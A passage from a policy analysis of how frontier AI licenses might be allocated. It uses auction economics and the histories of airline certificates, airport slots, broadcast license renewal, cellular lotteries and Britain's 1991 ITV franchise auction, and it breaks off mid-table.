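If companies could freely trade licenses, a bad first allocation might correct itself. Economists have studied this most closely for pollution permits. Suppose two factories each emit 10 tons of a pollutant, and the government issues permits for only 10 tons. Factory A can clean up its emissions for $30 a ton, and factory B for $50. If B receives the permits, it uses them and A cleans up. If A receives them, it can sell them to B for $40 a ton and clean up for $30 a ton. Either way, A cleans up at a total cost of $300 and B uses the permits, so the first allocation only decides which factory gets the permits' value.

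Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, under certain conditions, the initial distribution of rights between a polluter and its victims doesn't affect whether they reach an efficient result, and David Montgomery later proved a related result for permits. The property is politically useful because a government can set the cap on environmental grounds and let legislators hand out permits to win support, without raising the total cost of the policy.

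If the same were true of AI licenses, a government could win the incumbents' consent by giving them free licenses, and it would lose only money. A weak incumbent would sell its license to a newcomer that could make better use of it. But Hahn and Stavins identify six things that can undermine the property, and most of them would probably affect AI licenses.

| What can undermine independence | Would it affect AI licenses? |
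|---|---|
| Trades are costly to arrange | Yes, since the authority would have to vet every buyer |
| Some traders have market power | Yes, since a handful of companies would hold all the licenses |
| Future permit prices are uncertain | Yes, since the technology and the cap could both change |
| Future allocations depend on present conduct | Only if renewal favors companies that kept and used their licenses |
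| Some companies don't minimize their costs | Sometimes, since a state laboratory may value prestige or security more than money |
| Regulators treat companies differently | Probably, if they restrict foreign buyers |

A licensing authority might also ban trading, because it based its approval on a particular developer's staff and safeguards. The first holder would then keep the license until it expired or the authority revoked it. Unlike a factory's permit, an AI license could also make its holder the best qualified applicant, because developers get better at training models by training them. The same developer might then win an open competition ten years later, even if the original choice was arbitrary.

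### Why an incumbent may bid more

Market power is the biggest problem because the holder of an AI license competes with the companies that want to buy it. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied this problem for patents, asking whether a monopolist would spend more than a newcomer to obtain an invention that would let the newcomer into its market. The same reasoning applies to licenses.

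Suppose a monopolist earns 100. If a newcomer gets a second license, each company earns 40. The newcomer will pay up to 40 for the license. The monopolist will pay up to 60, because losing the auction would cut its profit from 100 to 40. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder remains, the newcomer drops out at 40 and the monopolist wins. It keeps 60 after paying for the license, 20 more than it would earn with a competitor. The public receives 40, but customers still have only one supplier.

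The newcomer can win only if the two companies would earn more together than the monopolist earns alone. This is unlikely when they sell similar products, since competition drives their prices down. Even a more capable newcomer can still lose. Suppose it would earn 60 and reduce the incumbent's earnings from 100 to 20. The newcomer will pay up to 60, but the incumbent will pay up to 80 to keep it out. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) examines their claim that even a monopolist that is inefficient at research can have an incentive to outspend more efficient rivals.

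Letting companies trade doesn't solve this. If the newcomer in the first example won the license in a lottery, the monopolist could offer to buy it for 50. Both would gain 10 from the sale. The monopolist would end up with the license whether the government had used grandfathering, an auction or a lottery. The first allocation would again decide only who got the money, but customers would be worse off than if the newcomer had kept the license and competed. An authority that wants competition must therefore control resales as well as the first allocation.

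Gilbert and Newbery's result applies better to license auctions than to the race to build the best model. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) classes their model as deterministic, meaning that a company with even a slight lead can be certain of staying ahead and can therefore scare off its rivals. Real research is uncertain, and a company can outspend everyone and still come second, whereas the highest bidder in an auction is certain to get the license.

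### Several incumbents and one more license

Frontier AI has several leading companies, which can make it easier for a newcomer to win a license. Suppose four incumbents each hold a license and earn 25. The government now auctions a fifth license, and if a newcomer wins it, each of the five companies will earn 16. Each incumbent would then lose 9, so it will pay no more than 9 to keep the newcomer out. The newcomer will pay up to 16, so it wins if the incumbents bid separately.

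Together, however, the four incumbents would lose 36. They could outbid the newcomer by contributing a little over 4 each, which would leave each almost 5 better off than if the newcomer had entered. Cramton and colleagues call for strict rules against collusion between bidders. Such rules would also have to cover shared ownership. An investor that owned two of the four incumbents would lose 18 if the newcomer entered, so it could outbid the newcomer without any agreement. Large technology companies already invest in AI developers, as Microsoft did in OpenAI.

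Incumbents that can't cooperate may fail to block a newcomer even when blocking it would be profitable for any one of them. Suppose the newcomer must spend 8 to set up its business, so that the license is worth only 8 to it. Each incumbent would pay 9 to keep it out, but would prefer that another incumbent paid, since they all benefit. *License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004) analyzes the case where each incumbent decides at random whether to bid, with odds that none of them can gain by changing. With these numbers, the paper's formula implies that each incumbent bids to block only about 7 percent of the time, and the newcomer gets the license about 74 percent of the time.

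This leads to their finding that selling more licenses can produce less entry. Suppose there are two incumbents and one extra license. Each incumbent may hold back, hoping the other will buy it, and a newcomer can buy it instead. With two extra licenses, each incumbent can buy one, so they share the cost of keeping newcomers out without having to agree on who pays. Raising the cap to help newcomers might therefore fail unless the government also limits how many licenses a company can hold.

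Limits on how many licenses a company can hold have a drawback in radio, where a company may provide better service by combining several blocks of spectrum. In AI the drawback would probably be small. If one license lets a company train as many approved models as it likes, a second is useful mainly for keeping it from someone else. A second could have real value, however, if each license came with a fixed allowance of computing power. With five licenses, four incumbents and a limit of one each, at least one license is left for a newcomer. With only four licenses, the incumbents could take them all, so the authority would have to reserve one if it wanted a newcomer to enter.

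Reserving a license doesn't have to cost the public money. In the first example, suppose two equally good newcomers want the license that the monopolist would otherwise buy for 40. If the monopolist can't bid, the newcomers bid the price up to 40, so the public receives the same amount and gets a second supplier. An unrestricted auction could even raise less. Cramton and colleagues note that if bidding is costly, newcomers who expect to lose won't take part, and the incumbent can then win at the minimum price. But a reserved license may go to a company with higher costs or a less attractive product than the incumbent's.

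A milder option is to give newcomers a discount. If a newcomer that values the license at 40 pays only 75 percent of its bid, it can bid up to about 53. It would need a discount of more than a third to outbid a monopolist willing to pay 60. To set the discount, the authority would also need to know roughly what the incumbent stood to lose, which the incumbent has little reason to reveal.

Restricting only the largest incumbent may not work either. Yoo, an economist at Korea University, showed that in auctions with one leading incumbent and many followers, limiting the leader's participation may or may not make entry more likely. One possible reason it can fail is that smaller incumbents can no longer rely on the leader to keep newcomers out, so they have to bid themselves. A limit that covers every incumbent avoids this problem.

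### Would today's leaders stay ahead anyway?

The choice between grandfathering and competition would matter less if the same few companies were going to dominate frontier AI whatever the government did. Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Training a model costs a lot, but answering one more question costs little, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost over more of them. Its customers also supply data that can improve the next model, which may attract more customers.

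Goldstein and Salib think these scholars exaggerate the cost of entry. By their rough figures, training a leading model costs about $1 billion, serving OpenAI's customers costs about $5 billion, and OpenAI's yearly revenue is more than $10 billion. One company could therefore serve that market for $6 billion and two for $7 billion, and the extra $1 billion is small compared with the revenue. They also argue that customer data matters less now that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check.

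However, Goldstein and Salib's comparison is too favorable to newcomers. A new company would pay as much as OpenAI does to train a leading model, but it would start without OpenAI's revenue or 900 million users. A developer must pay for research and failed experiments as well as the final training run. According to its prospectus, more than twice as much of Anthropic's computing budget went to training, research and its own use of Claude as to serving customers. Fixed costs therefore seem much larger, relative to the cost of serving customers, than their example suggests.

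Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about companies that follow close behind. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model in late 2024 for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research, but they reply that other companies can now use the results.

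Their evidence on which company leads is less useful for licensing. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in the past two or three years, but they don't count how often the lead changed hands or how long each company kept it. More importantly, turnover among leaders doesn't show that new companies are entering. Four grandfathered companies could take turns in first place every few months, making the industry look competitive, without any newcomer joining them. The evidence for entry is that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, and that xAI, the youngest of the four, reached the front soon after its founding in 2023.

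In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected more companies to reach the frontier. Developers had mainly improved their models by training them with ever more text and computing power, which favored a few rich companies. Caputo thought that if this approach reached its limits, many more companies would probably produce frontier models. Reinforcement learning became more important, but about a year later Goldstein and Salib still counted only about four companies at the frontier.

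Evidence from other industries also suggests that leaders often last. Kiedaisch reports that the 200 companies that spent the most on research in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's research spending in 2003. He also cites a review of 33 recent studies, 25 of which found that companies that innovate tend to keep innovating. But remaining among the top 200 is much easier than remaining among the top five. Some of these companies may also have lasted because they were good at research, whereas entrenchment means that early holders persist for reasons other than better performance. If today's AI leaders would stay ahead on merit, they need automatic licenses less, since they should do well in any contest that rewards merit.

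Licensing could also change the pattern that Goldstein and Salib describe. They estimate that followers are about six months behind the frontier. If regulators keep raising the threshold for a license as the frontier advances, these followers won't need one. License holders could then charge extra only for what six-month-old models can't do, so the scarcity rent would be small. But a follower without a license could never take the lead the way OpenAI and Anthropic once did. If the threshold instead stays fixed, cheaper training will bring more companies up to it every year, as Ball warns. Under a cap, most of them would have to stop there.

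## Airline certificates and airport slots

The theory that scarcity rent leads to entrenchment can be tested against the airline industry, where American regulators twice licensed incumbents automatically. Under a 1938 law they gave existing airlines the right to fly their routes, and in 1985 they gave incumbents the right to land at crowded airports.

### The certificates of 1938

The U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) required interstate airlines to hold a certificate from a new agency, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). An airline could get a certificate for the routes it already flew if it had operated continuously since May 14, 1938, about six weeks before the Act became law, unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. Anyone else had to show that the public needed the new service.

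According to Wikipedia's *Trunk carrier*, the agency considered 23 grandfather applications between 1939 and 1941 and denied three, two of them partly because the airlines had interrupted their service. That leaves 20 successful applicants, although histories usually give the number as 16. The 16 are probably only the trunk airlines, which flew the main interstate routes, and not small operators such as Wilmington-Catalina Airline, which served an island off California.

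The CAB never let another airline become a trunk carrier. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, written before Congress opened the industry in 1978, counts 79 airlines that had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, none of them successfully. The CAB blocked some applications by not acting on them. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, proposed to fly passengers across the continent for $75. The CAB did nothing for six years and then dismissed the application as "stale", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Aviation Act of 1975* (1976), a booklet promoting President Ford's reform bill. For most of the early 1970s the CAB also stopped considering major route applications, without announcing it.

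The 1938 Act did not limit the number of airlines, but the CAB limited it in practice by never agreeing that the public needed another trunk airline. The AI licensing proposals of 2023 had no cap either, but a regulator with enough discretion could impose one in the same way.

Newcomers did well in the markets that the CAB didn't regulate. It exempted airlines whose aircraft had 30 seats or fewer, and more than 200 of these commuter airlines were flying by 1976. It also didn't control the fares and routes of airlines that stayed within one state, such as Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas. The commuter airlines resemble AI developers that stay below a licensing threshold, because they could grow in number but couldn't challenge the leading airlines on the main routes.

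### What closed entry cost passengers

Senator Edward Kennedy, whose subcommittee held hearings on the CAB in 1975, used airlines that flew within a single state to show what passengers were missing. In the published debate *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), he noted that the 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco cost $32 on an airline the CAB did not regulate, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $56 on one it did. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, while American Airlines put 121 in the same model and filled 55 percent. On those figures, Pacific Southwest carried about 95 passengers per flight and American about 67.

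Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tested this comparison more carefully at the subcommittee's request. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) estimated what trunk airlines would have charged from 1969 to 1974 under less regulation. Actual fares were 22 to 52 percent higher, depending on the year, and cost passengers roughly $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion more annually. From 1939 to 1974, travel on CAB-regulated airlines grew about 230-fold, while mergers cut the number of trunk airlines to 11.

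GAO's estimate assumes that airlines could set their own fares as well as enter new routes, so it doesn't isolate the cost of keeping newcomers out. But fares and entry were connected. John Robson, who chaired the CAB from 1975 to 1977, pointed out that when two airlines share a route and nobody else can join them, neither has much reason to start a price war, and they compete with better meals and more frequent flights instead.

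The protected airlines were not especially profitable, partly because, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's view, they wasted their potential excess profit on competing for passengers. The costliest way they did this was by scheduling too many flights. Grandfathered AI developers might likewise spend much of their scarcity rent trying to outdo each other, and customers would still pay for it.

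### Entry after 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of routes and fares. Many airlines that started soon afterward failed, as did some older ones, including Eastern and Pan Am. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1996) counted 38 airlines that had started since deregulation and were flying in 1995. Fares had fallen overall and service had improved. A key reason, according to GAO, was competition from new airlines and from established airlines on new routes.

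The old leaders nonetheless remained the largest airlines. Of the seven largest in 1996, six (American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, TWA and United) had been trunk airlines under the CAB, and the seventh, USAir, had been a regional airline called Allegheny. The 38 newcomers were much smaller. Opening the industry therefore helped passengers long before it threatened the leaders. Size and experience probably explain some of the leaders' continued dominance, but deregulation also let them keep their landing rights at several of the country's most important airports.

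### How one slot passes from season to season

A slot is permission to land or take off at a congested airport at a particular time and date. Most of the world's congested airports follow guidelines from the Worldwide Airport Slot Board (WASB), on which airlines, airports and slot coordinators sit. WASB's *WASG Edition 1* (2020) revised how coordinators make the first allocation each season. An airline that used a series of slots at least 80 percent of the time can keep the series for the next equivalent season (summer to summer or winter to winter), a right called historic precedence. Slots that no airline claims this way go into a pool.

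IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that half the slots in the pool are for requests from newcomers. An airline counts as a newcomer if it would have fewer than seven slots at the airport on the day in question.

Suppose an airline holds a slot to land at 8 a.m. every Monday in the summer of 2026, which has 30 Mondays. If it uses the slot on at least 24 of them, or 80 percent, it keeps the slot for the summer of 2027, even if another airline wants it. If it uses the slot less often, the slot goes into the pool and a newcomer may get it. The newcomer must then meet the same 80 percent threshold in the summer of 2027 to keep the slot for 2028. What either airline does in the winter has no effect on its summer slot.

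Reserving half the pool for newcomers may give them few slots. If incumbents keep 95 percent of an airport's slots, newcomers get only 2.5 percent under this rule. An airline would also lose the preference early, because a seventh slot would make it an incumbent under the worldwide guidelines. GAO estimated in 1996 that an airline needs about six slots a day to compete effectively on a single route.

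The 80 percent rule can also make an empty flight worthwhile. Suppose the airline has landed 20 times by late September, has few bookings for the last weeks, and would lose $30,000 on each flight. Four more landings would cost it $120,000 and save a slot that might be worth $1 million. TTG Italia's *Slot aerei, Aci World* reports that many airlines have admitted to such "ghost flights". The article gives no count and covers a campaign by airports for new slot rules, so it is better evidence that the flights happen than that they are common.

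### Slots for sale in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limiting flights in 1969 at O'Hare in Chicago, National in Washington, and Kennedy and LaGuardia in New York. Like Iceland's fishing quotas, the limits were temporary at first and later became permanent. After deregulation, more airlines wanted to use these airports. In 1985 the Department of Transportation decided to let airlines buy and sell slots so that it would not have to choose which airlines got them.

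The department gave the slots free to whoever held them on December 16, 1985, but it declared that the government still owned them and reserved the right to take them back at any time. It gave each slot a random number that would determine the order of any withdrawals. It also kept about 5 percent of the slots at O'Hare, National and LaGuardia, and gave them away in early 1986 in a lottery for airlines that had few or none.

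These precautions did little to help newcomers. According to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1990), eight major airlines increased their share of slots from 70 percent to 96 percent between December 1985 and December 1988.

 GAO concluded that the rule had "virtually ended new entry" at the four airports.

| Airport | Largest holders' share of slots, 1986 | 1996 | Post-1978 airlines' share, 1986 | 1996 |
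|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hare | 66% | 87% | 6% | 1% |
| Kennedy | 43% | 75% | 9% | 7% |
| LaGuardia | 27% | 64% | 15% | 2% |
| National | 25% | 59% | 17% | 3% |

These are GAO's figures for domestic slots. The largest holders are two or three established airlines at each airport, plus a bank at Kennedy that held the slots TWA used. The 1986 figures are for January 1, before the government held a lottery to help newcomers. Newcomers ended up with a smaller share than they had before the lottery, and many of the winners went out of business or merged with established airlines.

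The leaders also gained slots through mergers and other airlines' bankruptcies, so trading was not the only cause. But newcomers could rarely buy slots. By 1996 a slot cost more than $2 million at peak times and $500,000 at other times. The six slots needed for a competitive service, three of them at peak times, would have cost at least $7.5 million, while incumbents had received most of theirs free. Holders seldom sold at any price. United had sold no slots at O'Hare in four years, and when it last sold some at LaGuardia and National, the buyer was USAir, already a major holder at both. This pattern is consistent with the theory that incumbents outbid newcomers, but it doesn't prove that United meant to keep newcomers out.

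The use rule didn't free many slots either. The FAA could take back a slot that its holder used less than 80 percent of the time, but a lease to another airline counted as use. Incumbents leased out slots they didn't need, and in July 1996 about 22 percent of leases were for less than 90 days. An airline already at the airport could use such a slot for an extra flight, but a newcomer could hardly start service with a slot that a competitor might take back within weeks.

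In 1994 Congress let the Department of Transportation create extra slots for newcomers in exceptional circumstances. The department interpreted that condition narrowly, and by October 1996 it had rejected two of the four requests it had received. It refused to let Spirit Airlines fly between Detroit and LaGuardia because Northwest already flew the route nonstop, even though passengers might have wanted a competitor to Northwest.

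The department's study shows how far it had moved toward the incumbents' view. The department estimated that abolishing the slot limits would bring consumers net benefits of $748 million a year across the four airports, after counting longer delays, and would not affect safety. It still recommended keeping the limits, partly because incumbents would lose the higher fares that a lack of competition let them charge.

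In 2008 the FAA tried to take back some slots at New York's three main airports and auction them. The government had said since 1985 that it owned the slots, but GAO concluded that the FAA had no legal authority to auction them. Airlines sued, and a federal court suspended the plan before any auctions took place. The FAA withdrew it in 2009.

### Fares and forced transfers

Anderson (1997), in *Domestic Aviation*, told the Senate that fares in 1995 were 31 percent higher at ten airports with barriers to entry than at 33 other large airports. That figure can't isolate the effect of slots, because only four of the ten airports had slot limits. The other six had leased most of their gates to established airlines for long periods, and four of those six had the highest fares.

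Better evidence comes from cases in which a newcomer got slots. A speaker opening a U.S. Senate hearing in the early 2000s credited JetBlue's success to an exemption that gave it 75 slots at Kennedy, and said the airline had reduced fares. These were new slots, so no incumbent had to give any up. GAO had recommended periodically taking back some grandfathered slots and reallocating them by lottery, but the department chose to grant more exemptions.

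Governments have found it easier to take slots from airlines that want something in return. The American Antitrust Institute (2015) counted seven airline mergers in the preceding decade, including that of American and US Airways. In 2013, those two airlines settled a lawsuit against their merger by agreeing to give up 104 slots at National and 34 at LaGuardia, which went to Southwest, JetBlue and Virgin America. Low-cost airlines would be expected to reduce fares on the routes where they used these slots. But the merger also removed a competitor from other routes, so lower fares on some routes wouldn't show that passengers gained overall. Virgin America merged with Alaska Airlines in 2016, as the lottery winners had merged with larger airlines thirty years earlier.

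### The airlines' case for continuity

Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, argued in the 1977 debate that airlines needed "order and stability" before they could commit large sums for decades. His board had questioned a $46 million, twenty-year lease because it didn't know whether American would still serve the city after the law changed. Robson replied that regulation had not attracted capital either. Apart from a few airlines, he said, the industry had received no private investment between 1969 and about 1975. Casey's example also shows that uncertainty about the law can discourage investment, and Congress could end that uncertainty by settling on any clear rule.

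IATA (2024) makes a similar case for slots. It supports keeping historic precedence and opposes auctions because, it argues, airlines need stability to plan. This is a good practical reason, since a flight needs an aircraft, a crew and a slot at each congested airport it uses, and passengers book months ahead. An airline that had to compete for every slot each season might win a landing slot in London without the matching departure slot in New York.

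But LaGuardia's history suggests that networks can survive a lot of change. The three largest holders there increased their share by 37 percentage points in ten years, so more than a third of the slots must have passed to them from others. The transfers came through sales, mergers and bankruptcies, and the airport kept running. The airlines that bought slots could choose when to do so, though, which is easier to plan for than a government withdrawal.

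A slow withdrawal with plenty of notice would address most of this concern. In 1994 the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey proposed taking back at most 3 percent of slots a year and giving them to newcomers and small incumbents by lottery. At 3 percent a year, an airline with 100 slots would still have had about 74 after ten years, even if it bought none.

### Reform in Europe and Britain

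The European Commission proposed replacing the EU's slot regulation in 2011. The proposal would raise the use requirement from 80 to 85 percent, and member states were still discussing it in June 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL. EBAA's *Airport rules on the runway* (2025) reports that the Commission has meanwhile started a wider review of whether the existing rules work. Britain's Department for Transport consulted in December 2023 on a new definition of newcomer and on restrictions on newly allocated slots. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, urged it in response to use market-based methods. Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have replaced historic precedence.

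Airports have become impatient with the slot system. In September 2026 their trade association, ACI World, compared it to "a 1970s operating system" in *Airports Council International World Calls for Modernisation of Outdated Airport Slot System*. But slot holders can resist when a government acts. After airlines had to move flights from Mumbai to a new airport nearby, IATA asked India to restore their historic slots for the summer of 2027 and warned of a dispute between governments, according to Business Standard's *Forced shift in flight operations may lead to diplomatic tangle*.

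### Needless training runs and safety pauses

An AI licensing authority might also adopt a use requirement, to stop incumbents from holding scarce licenses only to keep newcomers out. Suppose each license came with a yearly allowance of computing power for training, and a developer had to use 80 percent of it to keep the license. A developer that had used 70 percent by December might start a frontier training run it didn't need. Like an empty flight, the run would waste energy, but it could also add to the danger that licensing is supposed to reduce.

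The rule could also punish caution. A developer that trains at a steady rate but stops for three months to investigate a dangerous result would use only 75 percent of its annual allowance and lose its license. If it stopped for two months, it would use about 83 percent and keep the license.

Slot rules already excuse some interruptions. ACL's *Guidance to Historic Determination at Level 3 Airports* (2026), from the company that coordinates slots at British airports, explains that an airline that cancels flights for a justified reason keeps its historic precedence, and other airlines may use the slots in the meantime. EUbusiness describes a European Commission proposal that would give airlines 16 weeks to recover after Ukraine's airspace reopens before the use requirement applies again.

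However, these excuses mostly cover events outside an airline's control, such as an airport closure or a regulator's decision to ground a type of aircraft. An AI rule copied from them would protect a developer that paused on government orders, but not one that paused because its own tests raised safety concerns. The law would have to excuse voluntary safety pauses explicitly and require evidence of the reason, or an incumbent could leave a license idle and claim it was pausing for safety. Lending the unused allowance to newcomers would remove much of the incentive to do this, although newcomers could do little with an allowance they might lose in a few months.

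## Broadcast and mobile licenses

Airlines kept their slots for as long as they used them. American broadcasters' licenses, by contrast, expired every three years and anyone could apply to replace the holder, but challengers almost never won. Regulators tried other licensing methods for American cellular service, British television and European mobile networks, and some of these gave newcomers a better chance.

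### The right to a hearing

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1927 to keep broadcasters from owning the airwaves. The Act limited licenses to three years and required applicants to waive any claim to a frequency based on prior use. In 1928 the new Federal Radio Commission moved most stations to different frequencies, but it announced that when two stations had otherwise equal claims, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better right.

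The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over broadcast licensing in 1934. In 1944 Fetzer, a broadcaster in Michigan, applied for a new station in Grand Rapids, and Ashbacker, which ran a station in nearby Muskegon, asked to move to the same frequency. The FCC could not grant both. It gave Fetzer its license without a hearing and offered Ashbacker a hearing later. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945) that this deprived Ashbacker of the hearing the law guaranteed, because in practice Ashbacker now had to displace an established broadcaster.

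After *Ashbacker*, applicants for the same license had a right to a comparative hearing. The Court also noted that whoever holds the license when the hearing begins has an advantage. An AI regulator would create the same advantage if it gave incumbents provisional licenses and held the contest afterward.

### How renewal became almost automatic

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes one of these contests in *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1958). Six companies had applied for Channel 5 in Boston, and the FCC chose WHDH, which belonged to a local newspaper, as the best qualified. The FCC later reopened the case because the newspaper's publisher had met privately with the FCC's chairman. In 1969 it gave the channel to a challenger, Boston Broadcasters, because that company owned no other media in the city and its owners would help run the station.

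WHDH's case was unusual because the station had spent most of its years on the air under temporary permission, but it still alarmed broadcasters. To reassure them, the FCC issued a policy statement in 1970 that let an incumbent with a substantially good record and no serious failings keep its license without being compared with its challenger. The D.C. Circuit struck down the policy in *Citizens Communications Center* (1971), holding that challengers had a right to a full hearing under *Ashbacker* and that the FCC could not take it away by judging the incumbent first. The court did allow the FCC to give a superior record a lot of weight.

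The FCC then held the hearings and went on choosing incumbents. It chose Cowles Florida Broadcasting, which ran Channel 2 in Daytona Beach, over a challenger, Central Florida Enterprises. In 1978 Judge Wilkey of the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had preferred Cowles unreasonably and without substantial support in the record, and sent the case back. The FCC chose Cowles again, but under a new policy that treated renewal expectancy, the advantage a current license holder has over challengers, as one factor to weigh with all the others.

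The court accepted this in 1982 in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, repeating its view that past performance may be the best evidence of future performance. It had objected to earlier policies because they gave the incumbent a presumption that no challenger could overcome.

In practice, little changed. In 1984 Judge Mikva, in *Committee for Community Access*, complained of "yet another meandering effort" by the FCC to design its renewal hearings. The court had urged the FCC for years to make the hearings a real test for incumbents, and had still not seen a case in which the FCC properly denied an incumbent its renewal expectancy. Incumbents hardly ever lost their licenses because somebody else would do better, though they could lose them for misconduct. RKO General, for instance, lost its Boston television license because it had not been candid with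 the FCC.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended competition between incumbents and challengers at license renewal. It lets the FCC extend license terms to eight years, and requires it to renew a license if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The FCC may not consider whether another applicant would serve the public better, and can consider challengers only after it has refused the incumbent. This is close to the policy that the court struck down in 1971, but Congress, unlike the FCC, could change the statute on which the court had relied.

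Renewal expectancy lasted partly because an incumbent could show what it had broadcast, while a challenger could only show what it planned to broadcast. A challenger also had to pay for years of litigation with little hope of winning, so few tried. Meanwhile, people bought stations at prices that assumed renewal, so taking a license away could hurt an owner who had paid full price for it, as in Iceland's fisheries.

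### Tenure and investment

The FCC defended renewal expectancy on three grounds. A challenger's promises might not match the incumbent's proven service, replacing many incumbents could reshape the industry haphazardly, and broadcasters would invest more in good service if they could expect to keep their licenses.

Suppose a station could spend $10 million on a newsroom that would bring in an extra $2 million at the end of each year. If the owner discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the newsroom takes eight years to pay for itself. Three years of income are worth about $5 million, so an owner with a three-year license and no confidence in renewal would not build it.

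The argument is sound, but it supports a longer license as much as a renewal expectancy. An owner with an eight-year license could build the newsroom at the start even if it expected to lose the license at the end, but it would have less reason to build one in the sixth year. The regulator could address that by requiring a successor to buy useful equipment at a fair price. In 1996 Congress gave broadcasters both longer licenses and protection from challengers, although each was partly a substitute for the other.

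Tenure can also weaken the incentive to serve the public. A broadcaster that expects renewal regardless of its record will invest in whatever earns the most, which may not be local news. Renewal expectancy encourages good service only if a company can lose its license for a poor record.

WHDH's replacement, WCVB, suggests that protecting incumbents may have kept out better broadcasters. WCVB became known for its local programs, and in 1981 *The New York Times* reported that some people considered it the best station in America. But WHDH's parent newspaper closed in 1972, soon after losing the station's income, and WCVB's owners, who had received their license for free, sold the station in 1982 for $220 million. One success can't show that challengers were usually better, and incumbents lost so seldom that there are few other cases to compare.

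The FCC's first argument is stronger for AI than for television, because a developer that turns out to be careless might do permanent harm, while a disappointing television station can be replaced. A regulator could reasonably give a long safety record more weight than a promise. It would still sometimes have to show that a developer with a mediocre record could lose its license.

### The cellular head start

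In the early 1980s the FCC decided to license two cellular companies in each market. It reserved one license for the local telephone company and opened the other to everyone else. This was an unusual kind of grandfathering, because the telephone companies were incumbents in an older business and nobody yet had a commercial cellular network.

The telephone companies often agreed among themselves on who would take the reserved license. The other applicants had to go through comparative hearings, which took much longer. In Chicago the telephone company began service in October 1983 and its competitor in early 1985. In Los Angeles the gap was nearly three years, from 1984 to 1987.

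The value of the head start is hard to estimate because the telephone companies also received the license itself for free. But the industry was tiny when they had no competitors. The cellular trade association counted about 1.2 million subscribers nationwide at the end of 1987 and nearly 34 million at the end of 1995. Therefore, even in Los Angeles, most customers signed up when they had a choice of carriers.

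The second license also remained very valuable. McCaw Cellular built a national business largely by buying licenses that had gone to companies other than the local telephone company, and AT&T bought McCaw in 1994 for about $11.5 billion. The free license was probably worth more to the telephone companies than the early start. This comparison only partly applies to AI, because a cellular company that started late could buy the same equipment as its competitor, while an AI developer may learn things from its early models that it can keep secret.

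### What the lotteries attracted

Comparative hearings were too slow for the hundreds of smaller markets, so in 1984 the FCC turned to lotteries. It received nearly 400,000 applications. Many came from people who had no plan to run a telephone company and had bought ready-made applications from consultants. The economist John McMillan describes a group of dentists who won the license for Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million.

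It made sense for the dentists to apply. If 1,000 people enter a lottery for a license worth $10 million, each has a chance worth $10,000, so it makes sense to apply if filing costs $4,000. More people should keep joining until there are 2,500 applicants, who will together have spent $10 million, as much as the license is worth. The winner makes a large profit, but the applicants as a group gain nothing, and neither does the public.

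A lottery is fair in the narrow sense that every applicant has the same chance, but the FCC's lotteries did little for lasting competition because many winners sold their licenses to established companies. Stricter entry requirements and a ban on early resale would have kept out most of the speculators. The FCC instead began to auction licenses in 1994, and the first series raised $20 billion, twice the original estimate.

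### Britain's television auction

Britain's commercial television network, ITV, consisted of regional companies, each with its own license. Until 1991 a public authority chose the companies on merit. *The Conduct of Auctions for Broadcast Franchises* (Cave, 1989) reports that losing applicants resented this and complained that the authority had no clear criteria and answered to nobody.

Unlike the FCC, the British authority sometimes replaced incumbents. In the 1980 round it took licenses from Southern Television and Westward Television and gave them to newcomers TVS and TSW. A comparative hearing can therefore threaten incumbents if officials are willing to use it.

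Margaret Thatcher's government thought the companies inefficient and planned to give each license to the highest bidder. Parliament added safeguards in the Broadcasting Act 1990. The new Independent Television Commission (ITC) first checked whether each applicant's programs met a quality threshold and whether it could afford to provide them for the full ten years. It then opened the sealed bids, in which applicants offered a yearly payment to the Treasury. The highest bidder among those that passed would win, unless another applicant offered exceptionally high quality.

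The ITC received 40 applications for 16 licenses and announced the results in October 1991. The bid figures come from The Media Leader's *TV Franchise Winners*, which does not list a bid for one losing applicant for the breakfast license.

| License | Incumbent and its bid | Highest rival bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| National breakfast | TV-am, £14.13m | Sunrise, £34.61m | Sunrise |
| London weekdays | Thames, £32.69m | CPV-TV, £45.32m | Carlton, £43.17m |
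| South and southeast | TVS, £59.76m | Meridian, £36.52m | Meridian |
| Southwest | TSW, £16.12m | Westcountry, £7.82m | Westcountry |
| London weekends | LWT, £7.59m | LIB, £35.41m | LWT |
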